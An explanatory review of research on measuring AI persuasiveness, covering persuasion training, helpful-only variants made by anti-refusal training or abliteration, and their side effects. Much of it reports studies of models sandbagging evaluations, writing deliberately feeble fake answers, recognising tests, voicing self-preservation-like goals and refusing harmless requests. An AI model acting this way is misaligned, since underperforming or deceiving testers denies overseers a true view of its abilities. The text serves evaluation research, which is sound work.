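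The researchers tried to make models more persuasive through extra training. In the more successful method, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. For the open-weight Llama models, this added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smallest Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average.

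Persuasion training does not always reduce accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

A developer's ordinary training can have a larger effect than either method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. The researchers treat the two versions as the same size and differing only in their later training, though OpenAI has not published what it changed. A persuasion score can therefore go out of date when a developer updates a model without renaming it.

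Prompting produced the same pattern. Models told simply to be persuasive had an average effect of 8.34 points, and telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised it to 10.60. With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, of which 78% were accurate. It therefore made about 16 accurate claims per conversation instead of about 8, but also many more false ones.

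The false claims could be helping to persuade people, or they could be a by-product of making so many claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the study with several universities, and its *How do AI models persuade?* gives one possible explanation, which is that a model that packs in more and more information eventually runs out of reliable facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive.

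One Llama model was slightly less persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when told to use facts, but the difference was not significant. This is a fairly weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, so it shows little about how much more persuasive a model would be if it lied much more often.

If the false claims are mostly a by-product, honesty training should reduce a model's persuasiveness relatively little on political topics. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points and make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, would be inaccurate. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points, so removing 6.6 claims might lower the effect by around 2 points, to about 14.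 This estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from a correlation and a more honest model might replace the false claims with true ones. Still, it suggests a much smaller proportional loss than the fall from 11.9 to 4.83 on conspiracy theories.

Other researchers have found that prompting models to use more information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT substantially less persuasive. The 2-point estimate may therefore not apply to models outside the study.

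### From an instruction to honesty training

Study 3 tested an instruction in the prompt, and honesty training could have quite different effects. Anyone who writes the prompt can delete the instruction, whereas training remains in the model when the prompt changes, although a prompt that permits lying may override it. In Study 2, standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories when it had permission to lie, even though it had been through OpenAI's safety training.

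Study 1 does not show what happens without honesty training either. FAR.AI's fine-tuning was meant to minimise refusals, so it may have left any honesty training partly in place. Isolating the effect of honesty training would require two models that differed only in that training, and none of these experiments included such a pair.

The later version of the conspiracy paper adds a fourth study that comes somewhat closer. Its 1,272 participants each talked to one of four newer models with normal safety settings. The prompt again permitted the models to invent evidence, so any reluctance came from the models themselves. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote a theory.

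| Model | Attempt rate | Share of claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro, but its average effect was larger. A model can therefore get a high score while avoiding many of the lies it could tell. The comparison does not show that lying less makes a model more persuasive, because the models differ in many ways besides honesty.

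The score also depends on which outcome is measured. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Claude, Grok and Gemini all raised belief in the theory substantially, but none of them significantly increased, in the statistical sense, the share of participants willing to post in favour of it. When the models argued against the theories, that share fell by 23.9 percentage points. A test that measured only posting would have given all three models low scores for promoting conspiracy theories, even though they had made false claims freely and changed people's beliefs.

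GPT-5.2's conversations were much more like the non-compliant ones in Study 3. It argued against the theory it was supposed to promote in 62.5% of cases and refused in 15.6%. It changed people's beliefs considerably, but in the direction opposite to its instructions, so its score of −14.0 does not mean that it is a poor persuader.

The overall score of −14.0 also doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 promotes a conspiracy theory when it tries. If those attempts had no effect, the other conversations must have lowered belief by an average of 17.8 points. If the attempts raised belief by 20 points, about as much as Grok's overall average, the other conversations must have lowered it by an average of 23.3. Both figures are plausible, because the other three models lowered belief by between 17.1 and 25.3 points when the researchers told them to argue against a theory.

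The small difference between Studies 1 and 2 therefore applies to GPT-4o, a 2024 model whose guardrails rarely affected its behaviour on this topic, so removing them should not change its score much. GPT-5.2 made an attempt in only about a fifth of its conversations, so removing its guardrails could change its score a great deal, but the researchers did not test a version without them.

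## Testing helpful-only versions of a model

Some transcripts contain no persuasion attempts to learn from because the model refused the task. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran MakeMeSay, a game in which a model has to get its conversation partner to unknowingly say a secret codeword. Claude-Fable-5.1 refused every game. It also refused nearly every round of MakeMePay, where the model plays a con artist asking for money.

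To estimate e1, the model's effect when it tries to persuade, testers need a helpful-only version that will follow instructions to persuade. They test the deployed model and the helpful-only version with the same instructions, the same topics and the same kind of participants. If the helpful-only version is more persuasive, the difference estimates how much the safety training suppressed the model's persuasive effect, provided nothing else about the model changed.

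The model in the earlier example tried to persuade in 60% of its conversations and moved people by 12 points when it did, for a score of 7.2. If its helpful-only version tries every time and scores 15, the gap is 7.8 points. Refusals account for 4.8 of these, since the deployed model would have scored 12 if it had always tried with its usual effect. The other 3 points come from the deployed model weakening its answers when it did try.

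The proviso matters because a procedure that removes refusals can alter the model in other ways too:

measured gap = suppressed effect + side effects

Suppose safety training suppresses 5 points of a model's persuasion score, and removing that suppression also makes the model a clumsier conversationalist, which lowers its score by 5 points. The helpful-only and deployed versions would then score the same, and the developer would reach the reassuring but wrong conclusion that the deployed model's low score reflects a real lack of ability. The small gap between GPT-4o with and without its refusals on conspiracy theories could in principle hide such a cancellation.

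### Ways of making a helpful-only model

The most direct way to measure a model's persuasive ability is to test a version that has not had harmlessness training. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can do this, but academic researchers usually have only the released model.

An early version of the model also lacks anything else the model learned in later training, and it may still refuse. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, researchers took base models, which have only learned to predict text, and taught them to follow instructions using only harmless maths transcripts. Some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests, presumably because their original training text contained many examples of AI assistants refusing.

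Another route is anti-refusal training, which rewards a model for complying with unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it. The trained model refused almost no unsafe requests, and its score on a test of graduate-level science held up. The released model had scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, a result that could be mistaken for ignorance of biology. After further training that removed the refusals and also improved its biology, it scored above the human experts.

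Helpful-only versions can lose some general ability, and the loss varies between models. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) published helpful-only versions of several open-weight models. The original Qwen3-32B refused 89% of a set of harmful requests, and the Jinx version refused none. Its accuracy on a maths test fell from 87.1% to 80.1%. Qwen3-8B lost nearly 12 points on the same test, but Qwen3-14B lost less than half a point.

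Researchers can also edit refusal out of a model directly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal in each one depended on a single direction in its internal activity, meaning one pattern across the numbers the model computes as it reads. Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous. Permanently removing the direction from a model's weights is now called *abliteration*, and many of the "uncensored" models shared online were made this way.

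A more recent approach trains the model to have a character for which compliance is normal. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained small open models to adopt 11 personas, each described in a short constitution, partly using text in which the model reflects on itself. The 2026 study adapted this method with a constitution that describes a helpful-only assistant. It trained models on conversations about the constitution and on examples of compliance. Some versions also learned from synthetic documents, machine-written texts based on the constitution.

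### Whether anything else changes

Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests before and after the edit to check for side effects. In the largest model from each of five families, scores for general knowledge, science questions and maths moved by at most 1.5 points. But all five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and misinformation, which are also common subjects in persuasion tests. A model that repeats falsehoods more readily may be better at arguing for them and worse at talking people out of them.

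*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, looked for side effects on a task that the models never refuse. Given identical briefings, Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and an abliterated version of each made 21,600 predictions in total about whether Polish shares would rise or fall. Since there were no refusals to remove, any difference between a model and its abliterated version had to be a side effect.

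The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Each model also had to write a sentence against its own prediction, and the abliterated versions wrote longer sentences with fewer words of doubt. For Qwen, these words fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per hundred. Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after the run, so this result is more tentative than the one about predicted rises. Stated confidence rose substantially in Qwen and fell very slightly in Gemma.

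A model that hedges less and writes more may well persuade real people better. If safety training taught the model to hedge, the stronger effect without hedging is part of what the comparison is meant to measure. If the hedging came from somewhere else, the stronger effect is a side effect, and the gap between the two scores includes something that safety training never suppressed. The two scores alone don't show where the hedging came from.

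Fafuła also had to discard a complete run because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which wrapped the model's instructions in stray brackets and symbols. A tester who downloads a ready-made variant could easily mistake the effects of such a fault for those of safety training.

The 2026 study covers a wider range of behaviour. The researchers tested five existing helpful-only models: the Jinx version of Qwen3-32B, an abliterated Qwen3.5, and helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They then applied simple anti-refusal training to Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, and many of the same faults appeared. As a control, they replaced the examples of harmful compliance with the same amount of harmless data and saw no severe misalignment. The faults therefore seem to come from learning to comply with harmful requests.

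The style of the training examples may also matter. One reader of the study, who had spent a week on similar experiments, reported that examples of plain, neutral compliance caused much less misalignment than examples of eager or obedient compliance.

### What the faults do to a persuasion score

The researchers did not measure persuasion, so the effects on a persuasion score have to be inferred from the faults they found.

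Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests, as did helpful-only Opus 4.5 to a lesser extent. If the helpful-only version in the earlier example had refused a fifth of the time and had no persuasive effect in those conversations, it would have scored 12 instead of 15. The gap between it and the deployed model would have been 4.8 points, exactly the amount that the deployed model's refusals explain. A tester who assumed that the helpful-only version always complied would wrongly conclude that the deployed model never weakened its answers.

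Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer they had just given. Participants in a persuasion test are likely to question the model too. A half-convinced participant who asks whether the model stands by its argument could get a retraction, which might undo or even reverse the persuasion. A judge that reads only the first reply would still count the conversation as an attempt, so the weaker result would look like a lack of skill.

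Most of the existing helpful-only models supported users who expressed delusions. The researchers suggest that learning not to refuse harmful requests can generalise into not questioning even absurd statements. This sycophancy could raise or lower a persuasion score, depending on what participants already believe. A model that goes along with people's beliefs should be good at strengthening the views of participants who already agree with the position it argues for, but bad at changing the minds of those who disagree. Google DeepMind's study counted strengthened and flipped beliefs separately, so a sycophantic version of the model might have raised the first count and lowered the second. In a test that averages all participants together, the two effects could cancel out and show no change.

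Helpful-only versions also tend to be colder. In one test, the user mentioned something painful, such as a breakup or a bereavement, and then asked an unrelated question. Standard models almost always expressed sympathy as well as answering, while many helpful-only versions just answered. This probably makes a model little less persuasive in an argument about tax policy, but it could matter much more in a simulated romance scam, where the model has to build trust over a long conversation and a human scammer would fake sympathy. Asking for empathy in the system prompt brought back some of the warmth, so testers can partly fix this without retraining.

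Some of the models showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. Jinx sometimes recommended crimes or expressed a wish for world domination in reply to ordinary questions. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned replies far less often, and these mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. A misaligned reply during a sales pitch would presumably put the participant off, but a misaligned model might also lie or threaten without being told to, which could raise its score.

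Removing a model's refusals can also leave a trained slant in place. Qwen models learn to avoid topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In the discussion under the study, one of the researchers reported how Qwen3.5 answered questions about such topics. The original model refused or took the party's line in 93.5% of cases, and 72.5% were party-line answers. The abliterated version never refused and took the party's line in 96.5% of cases. If testers told this version to argue against the party, they might see no refusals and still get a low score that has little to do with skill.

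Sandbagging is an even more serious problem. The researchers repeated an existing arithmetic test in which the model reads that doing well will interfere with a goal it has been given. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than the standard Opus 4.5. The other existing helpful-only models did so about as often as their standard counterparts, or less often. The difference was partly due to evaluation awareness. The standard Opus 4.5 often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version reasoned that its goal came before accuracy.

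This again leaves testers with a low score they cannot interpret, which is the problem the helpful-only version was meant to remove. An ordinary persuasion test may be less exposed to this because it gives the model the goal of persuading, and a model that puts that goal first has good reason to try hard. The risk is greater if the model has some other goal, or if the test materials mention that persuasive models will be retrained. Testers can keep such material out of the prompt more easily than they can rule out a goal the model already has.

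### What character training repaired

Compared with simple anti-refusal training, training on the helpful-only constitution reduced misalignment and regret and made the Qwen models less censored, while compliance with harmful requests stayed high. The models still often supported users' delusions, even though part of the training was meant to prevent this.

Training on the constitution also made helpful-only models easier to steer. Most of the existing helpful-only models kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, but those trained on the constitution followed such instructions better. Testers can therefore run the same weights with and without an instruction to be cautious, and any difference in persuasion must come from the prompt. This comparison shows how much caution alone can reduce persuasion, though it does not measure what safety training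 did to the deployed model.

The versions that also learned from synthetic documents had the most consistent characters and very rarely expressed regret. But they sandbagged significantly more than the standard models and the other helpful-only versions, whether or not the prompt gave them a goal. In some cases the model's reasoning referred to a goal nobody had given it, such as being deployed or avoiding having its knowledge removed.

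Training on synthetic documents can also improve a model's behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended character before the usual alignment training, which substantially reduced misaligned behaviour when the models acted as agents. Perhaps such documents make a model follow its described character more closely, and a character built around compliance has less to stop it from underperforming to serve a goal. Neither group tested this explanation.

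For a persuasion test, the version trained on the constitution without the documents looks like the better choice. Testing a simple anti-refusal version alongside it would help. If both versions move people by similar amounts, a fault that only one of them has is less likely to explain the result. Sycophancy could still explain it, since both versions have it.

### Why a helpful-only score is not a ceiling

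A model that will write a scam may not have been trained to write good ones. Wallace and colleagues therefore treat removing refusals and training a model in a dangerous field as separate steps. When they did both for biology, gpt-oss improved substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it got better at biology. They assume an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

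Training can make a model more persuasive, as the gains from training Llama models on political topics suggest. A helpful-only score therefore estimates only how persuasive a model could be with its refusals removed. Someone who also trained the model to persuade, or who found a better prompt, might make it more persuasive than that.

Further training can make a helpful-only model more misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o already had a misalignment score of 7%, and that fine-tuning it on some harmless datasets raised the score by up to a factor of three. A developer who trains a helpful-only model further to find its limits would need to check it again afterwards.

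### Checks before the persuasion test

The variant's attempt rate should be close to 100%, and indirect refusals must not count as attempts. In one test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, models had to write a paragraph supporting a false answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued as asked, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

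A variant that complies in one setting may still refuse in another, so testers should measure the attempt rate with the same prompts they will use in the persuasion test and follow each conversation to the end. Arditi and colleagues found that one edited Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 4.4% of harmful requests with its default system prompt and to 62.9% without it.

The variant should also persuade as well as the deployed model on harmless topics, where neither has a reason to hold back. If it does worse there, the difference estimates the damage. Suppose the deployed model scores 10 on harmless topics and 7.2 on harmful ones, while the variant scores 8 and 13. The raw gap on harmful topics is 5.8 points, and adding back the 2 points of damage gives 7.8. This assumes that the damage is the same on both kinds of topic.

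If the variant does *better* on harmless topics, the result is harder to interpret. The procedure may have improved the model in some unrelated way, or safety training may have made the deployed model too cautious even on these topics. In the second case, the extra points reflect suppressed ability, and subtracting them would be a mistake.

Showing that two versions are equally persuasive takes many participants. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, a test with 500 participants per version measures the difference to within about 2.5 points. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 3,100 per version. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the versions are equal.

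General ability takes less work to check. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested their fifteen models on knowledge and reasoning and on following instructions, then combined the two scores. On five of the eight persuasion tests that gave repeatable results, the ranking of the models followed the combined score, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.90. A variant that has lost a lot of general ability will probably persuade less well for that reason alone. A loss of a point or two should matter much less, since those correlations come from models ranging from very small to some of the most capable available.

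Passing the ability check is not enough. In Fafuła's experiment, the two versions of Qwen followed the formatting instructions equally well but differed in optimism and in how they expressed doubt.

A variant that fails one of these checks but scores high with real participants still shows that a modified version of the model can change people's minds. If it scores low, the developer needs to repair it or build another before treating a low score as evidence that the model can't persuade people.

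## What strategic withholding is and when models have done it

Strategic withholding requires more than trained reluctance, which needs only a request that safety training taught the model to avoid. To sandbag on a persuasion test, a model has to recognise that it is being tested, connect a high score with some consequence, prefer to avoid that consequence, and then persuade people less well than it could without making this obvious. If any of these conditions is not met, a low score must have another cause.

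### What a model needs in order to sandbag

Recent models can often recognise a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that AISI gave the model scenarios where it could compromise AI safety research. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of them. But when AISI asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic imitations in pairwise comparisons, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7. AISI adds that some evidence suggests models can act on such knowledge without mentioning it.

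A model may find a persuasion test harder to recognise when the participants are human, because real people write half of each conversation. Simulated participants don't provide this realism. An instruction to frighten someone into buying a useless supplement would look odd in either setting.

Ordinary persuasion tests probably come least close to meeting the condition about consequences. The prompt usually gives the model a position to argue for and doesn't mention a score. The model would have to work out that developers and regulators treat persuasion as a risk, and that a strong result could lead to retraining or restrictions. Mentioning research does not seem to lead models to this conclusion, since Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade *less* often after FAR.AI removed the mention of a study and one other sentence from its prompt.

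To withhold strategically, a model must also have a goal that a high score would obstruct. Testers usually supply that goal, but some helpful-only models trained on synthetic documents referred to goals that nobody had given them. Anthropic examined Opus 5 with a tool that translates internal activity into short descriptions, and some of the descriptions mentioned "self-preservation" when the model wrote notes for its own later sessions. They described the notes and did not express a wish to survive, so they are weak evidence that the model has such a preference. A persuasion test also gives the model an opposing goal by telling it to persuade.

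The biggest difference between persuasion and other tests is how easily a model can hide its underperformance. On a multiple-choice test, it has to give wrong answers, and these can form a pattern. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model, followed an instruction to sandbag by favouring certain answer positions, with 57.9% of its answers on options E and F. A model that carefully avoids the right answers can also reveal that it knows them, because someone who doesn't know them should score at chance, not well below it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this principle from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to check whether a patient's symptoms are genuine.

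A persuasive message has no correct answer, and no score expected from random guessing to compare it with. A model can deliberately hold back by leaving out its best example, never asking what the participant cares about, or writing in a dull tone, and every message will still look like an honest attempt. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested detection methods only on tasks with clear correct answers, and notes that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks.

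Some tasks make it hard for a model to underperform even when it intends to. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), cues about the consequences of a test led models to underperform, but less so when they were writing code. The models wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag, then produced correct code. The researchers suggest that coding tasks are more robust to sandbagging because the code has to run. Persuasive prose has no such requirement, so it should be easier for a model to weaken deliberately.

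A model may need to withhold only a little persuasion to avoid raising concern. If a developer becomes concerned at 10 points and the model can move people by 11, it has to give up only a little over 1 point to stay below that level. In the earlier example, measuring a difference to within 1 point took about 3,100 participants per version.

The model would have difficulty aiming that precisely, though. On an arithmetic test, a model can count its deliberate mistakes, but on a persuasion test it normally has no access to the final ratings, and it has no information about how its other conversations went. It could be dull in every conversation, but it could not easily bring the average to 9.5.

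These conditions overlap with the skills that make manipulation dangerous. Dassanayake and colleagues list situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want) as prerequisites for a manipulation attack. A model that lacks these skills would also struggle to sandbag, so showing that they are absent would make its low score more credible. But this reasoning does not cover simpler persuasion. After extra training, the smallest Llama model in the UK study moved people by about 9 points on political issues, and it probably did not need much strategic planning to do so.

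### Tests that give the model a reason

In the best-known demonstration of sandbagging, from 2024, Meinke and colleagues gave models arithmetic questions and documentation from which they could learn that high scores would trigger a loss of ability. Some models underperformed on purpose.

*Below-Chance Blindness* calls this behaviour spontaneous, which is fair in that nobody told the models to underperform. But the researchers had written a scenario with a test and a penalty for doing well, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes the finding as coming from "crafted scenarios". The models are also old by now, but the repeat with helpful-only Opus 4.5, described in the previous section, is more recent evidence that this kind of scenario can still produce sandbagging.

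Some later tests leave the model less to work out for itself. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), models answer questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. The prompt warns that if the model is found to have advanced knowledge, it will not be deployed and its weights will be deleted. It then permits wrong answers and points one out. The researchers check whether the model's reasoning attributes its answer to this instruction. This tests whether a model is open about sandbagging, but does not show whether it would have thought of sandbagging on its own.

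In *Propensities Please*, the model answers data-analysis questions in a supposed test of whether it could falsify research. It learns that it has answered 10 questions correctly so far, and that models with more than 10 correct answers go through a procedure that removes their ability to sabotage research and significantly reduces their other abilities. Its next correct answer would therefore trigger the procedure. The model also knows that its developers want it to do its best, but its system prompt gives it the goal of helping as many users as possible and tells it to underperform covertly.

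This test counts an answer as sandbagging only if it is wrong and a judge model, after reading the whole transcript, concludes that the error was deliberate. The first requirement excludes models that only talk about sandbagging, and the second excludes honest mistakes. A persuasion test could keep the second requirement but has no equivalent of the first. A judge might see in the model's reasoning that it planned to be dull, but could not check from a single conversation whether the model carried out the plan.

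These experiments all show that models can sandbag when someone gives them a reason to, and in some cases an instruction. None of them tested persuasion, and they can't show how often a model would find such a reason by itself.

### Searches for spontaneous cases

Developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have searched the transcripts of ordinary tests to find out whether models sandbag without being set up to do so. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes using an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts. The search found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

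Anthropic ran a similar search on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or unhelpfulness. A researcher then reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging.

Anthropic also looked for tasks on which later versions of Opus 4.6 did clearly worse than earlier ones from the same training run, since a model might start sandbagging partway through training without ever mentioning it. It found eight such tasks out of about 200. On three tasks about weapons of mass destruction, the later versions refused, while a helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly, which is the pattern trained reluctance should produce. Anthropic attributed three other drops to nearly saturated tests and a quirk in how the model handled shorter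 contexts. The last two drops, also on weapons tasks, came with very few refusals. Anthropic could not fully explain them but thinks they reflect harmless variation in behaviour.

For Opus 5, Anthropic checked 850 transcripts and found 18 that seemed at all suspicious. In 16 of these, the model found a way to get more points from the grader in a cyber or AI research test, but decided that this would be gaming the test. The equivalent in a persuasion test would be a model that chose not to beg participants to move the slider, even though begging would raise its score. The lower score would be little evidence of how well it could persuade. In the other two transcripts, on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, the model left some limitations out of its answer or gave an answer that did not match its description. Anthropic concluded that it had generally seen no sandbagging that would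 have affected the results.

If the grader could catch every case of sandbagging, finding none in 1,000 random transcripts would put the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Sandbagging that rare would hardly change an average score, so the samples are large enough. The main weakness is that the grader may miss cases. AISI found that monitors struggle to tell sandbagging from honest mistakes, especially on difficult tasks. Telling them apart should be even harder in persuasion, because even a persuasive model fails to change many people's minds.

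The searches also depend heavily on models stating their intentions. Anthropic thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes saying so, but accepts that this may become a larger concern with more capable models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it remarkable that anyone can hope for models to reveal their intentions in this way at all. He doubts that they will keep doing so, and suspects that they would stop just when it mattered most.

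Nobody appears to have published a case of spontaneous sandbagging on a persuasion test, but hardly anyone has looked for one. The Opus 5 sample came from tests on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. The Opus 4.6 search covered the tests required by Anthropic's safety policy, which do not include persuasion. AISI's summary does not break its transcripts down by subject.

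A little indirect evidence suggests that models are not hiding their ability to persuade on a large scale. In 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* placed most of the models it tested in its early-warning zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively. None of them reached that zone for cyber attacks. Models that hid every dangerous ability would presumably have hidden their persuasiveness too, though a model could still have deliberately lowered its score by a few points.

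### Answers that are wrong on purpose

Some models appear to comply with harmful requests but give deliberately useless answers. When someone asked QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for dangerous chemistry, it listed chemicals and described how to make them, but two of them do not exist. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) studied this behaviour in more than 80 models.

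In the main experiment, each model received a harmful request and had to give up helpfulness by refusing, harmlessness by complying, or honesty by writing a fake answer. The prompt included an example of each option, and the model reasoned about the choice before answering. Many models preferred faking to refusing. This preference was stronger in larger and newer Gemini models from Google, while GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never chose to fake. Grok 3 was honest, but Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not.

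The researchers could not find out why. Across 41 models, faking had a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with general ability (0.21). Turning reasoning on or off in the Qwen3 models made no significant difference, and models that faked more were no more likely to lie on a separate honesty test. Because the prompt offered faking as an option, the results show what models prefer when given the choice, not how often they would fake an answer in an ordinary test.

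In a second experiment, researchers told the models to write fakes to test their skill at it. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro deceived every automated judge they tried, including those meant to separate willingness from accuracy.

To confirm that models were giving wrong answers on purpose, Panfilov and colleagues used school maths problems in two versions, one with a harmless story and one with a harmful story. When instructed to answer harmful questions dishonestly, some models gave wrong answers to harmful versions of problems they had solved in the harmless version. The researchers also trained QwQ-32B to do this without being instructed. It often treated the harmful versions as ordinary maths and answered them correctly, so its wrong answers depended on whether it classified the request as harmful.

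A model could fake a persuasive message in the same way, although Panfilov and colleagues did not test persuasion. It might write an angry, urgent sales pitch with an argument that nobody would fall for. In a chemistry test, an automated judge would mistake the fake for real help, so the model would look more dangerous than it is. A judge that rates persuasive messages might make the same mistake. In a test with human participants, the model would look less dangerous than it is, because the participants would not be persuaded. An attempt counter would still record an attempt, so the model would appear to have tried hard and failed.

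A fake pitch also differs from the softened answers that safe-completion training produces. If a tester asks for a frightening pitch for a supplement and the model writes a calm, accurate description, someone reading the transcript can see that the model didn't write what was requested. A fake pitch looks like what the tester asked for, so the reader would be less likely to notice that the model was holding back.

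Panfilov and colleagues do not classify their finding as sandbagging, in which a model deceives an evaluator who will decide whether to deploy it. The models they studied deceive a malicious user and otherwise do what their developers intended. On a persuasion test, however, the evaluator makes the harmful request, so a deception meant for scammers would mislead the developer about what the model can do, even if the model never considered its score.

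### Sorting the cases in between

Safety training might also teach a model not to display a dangerous ability, without teaching it to refuse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that hidden underperformance could arise by accident if anti-refusal training corrects only explicit refusals. The resulting model could agree to every request and still perform badly. It would pass a check on its attempt rate, and testers might accept it as a helpful-only version.

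A model with good motives can still withhold strategically. Suppose it argues unpersuasively because a high score might encourage a political party to use it on voters. Its concern for voters may come from safety training, but it is holding back because of what the score would lead to. Most developers would also approve of the goal in *Propensities Please*, which is to help as many users as possible.

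Three questions help to sort such cases: whether the model discloses that it is holding back, whether its underperformance depends on the consequences of the score, and whether it also underperforms on harmless tasks. The table applies these questions to four models in a persuasion test.

| What the model does | Disclosed? | Depends on the score's consequences? | Extends to harmless tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
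| Refuses to write a frightening sales pitch | Yes | No | No |
| Writes a pitch that looks frightening but is deliberately feeble | No | No | No |
| Argues flatly after reading that persuasive models lose abilities | No | Yes | Yes, if harmless topics count towards the score |
| Argues flatly because it thinks a dangerous ability should not be shown | Perhaps in its reasoning | Depends on why it thinks so | Probably not |

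Strategic withholding, unlike trained reluctance, depends on the consequences of the test. The refusal and the fake pitch should stay the same whether the tester plans to retrain the model or delete the results. The fake pitch is therefore a form of trained reluctance, even though it involves more deception than most people would associate with reluctance. The model that argues weakly so that it can keep its abilities should argue better once the threat of retraining is gone.

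The last model in the table could belong in either category. If it follows a rule against showing dangerous abilities, it will hold back however the score will be used. If it holds back because of who will see the result, it may try harder once it is told that only a safety team will. Testers might be able to tell which from its reasoning. Otherwise, they would have to change the consequences of the score and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

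A model that discloses its underperformance is unlikely to be sandbagging in any serious sense, because the disclosure gives testers a reason to distrust the low score.

Performance on harmless tasks is a less reliable clue. If a model moves people by 10 points on harmless topics and 4 on harmful ones, it looks reluctant, but a careful sandbagger could produce the same scores. A model that scores 4 on both looks more like one that is deliberately keeping its overall score low, or one that lacks the skill. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* cites earlier work by van der Weij and colleagues in which frontier models underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their general performance. Reluctance can also affect harmless topics, as may have happened when Gemini 3 Pro argued for invented food supplements.

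### Does the label matter?

For some purposes, the cause of the underperformance makes little difference. If a model could move people by 12 points but moves them by only 4 in a test, a developer who relies on the test result will underestimate the risk. A developer about to publish a model's weights, for example, mainly needs to know how persuasive someone else could make it.

The cause matters more for predicting what the model will do after release. A reluctant model should also hold back when a scammer asks for a frightening pitch, but a model that underperformed to protect its abilities might give the scammer the full 12 points without a jailbreak, unless its safety training also makes it reluctant. Such a model might also persuade people without being asked if that served a goal of its own.

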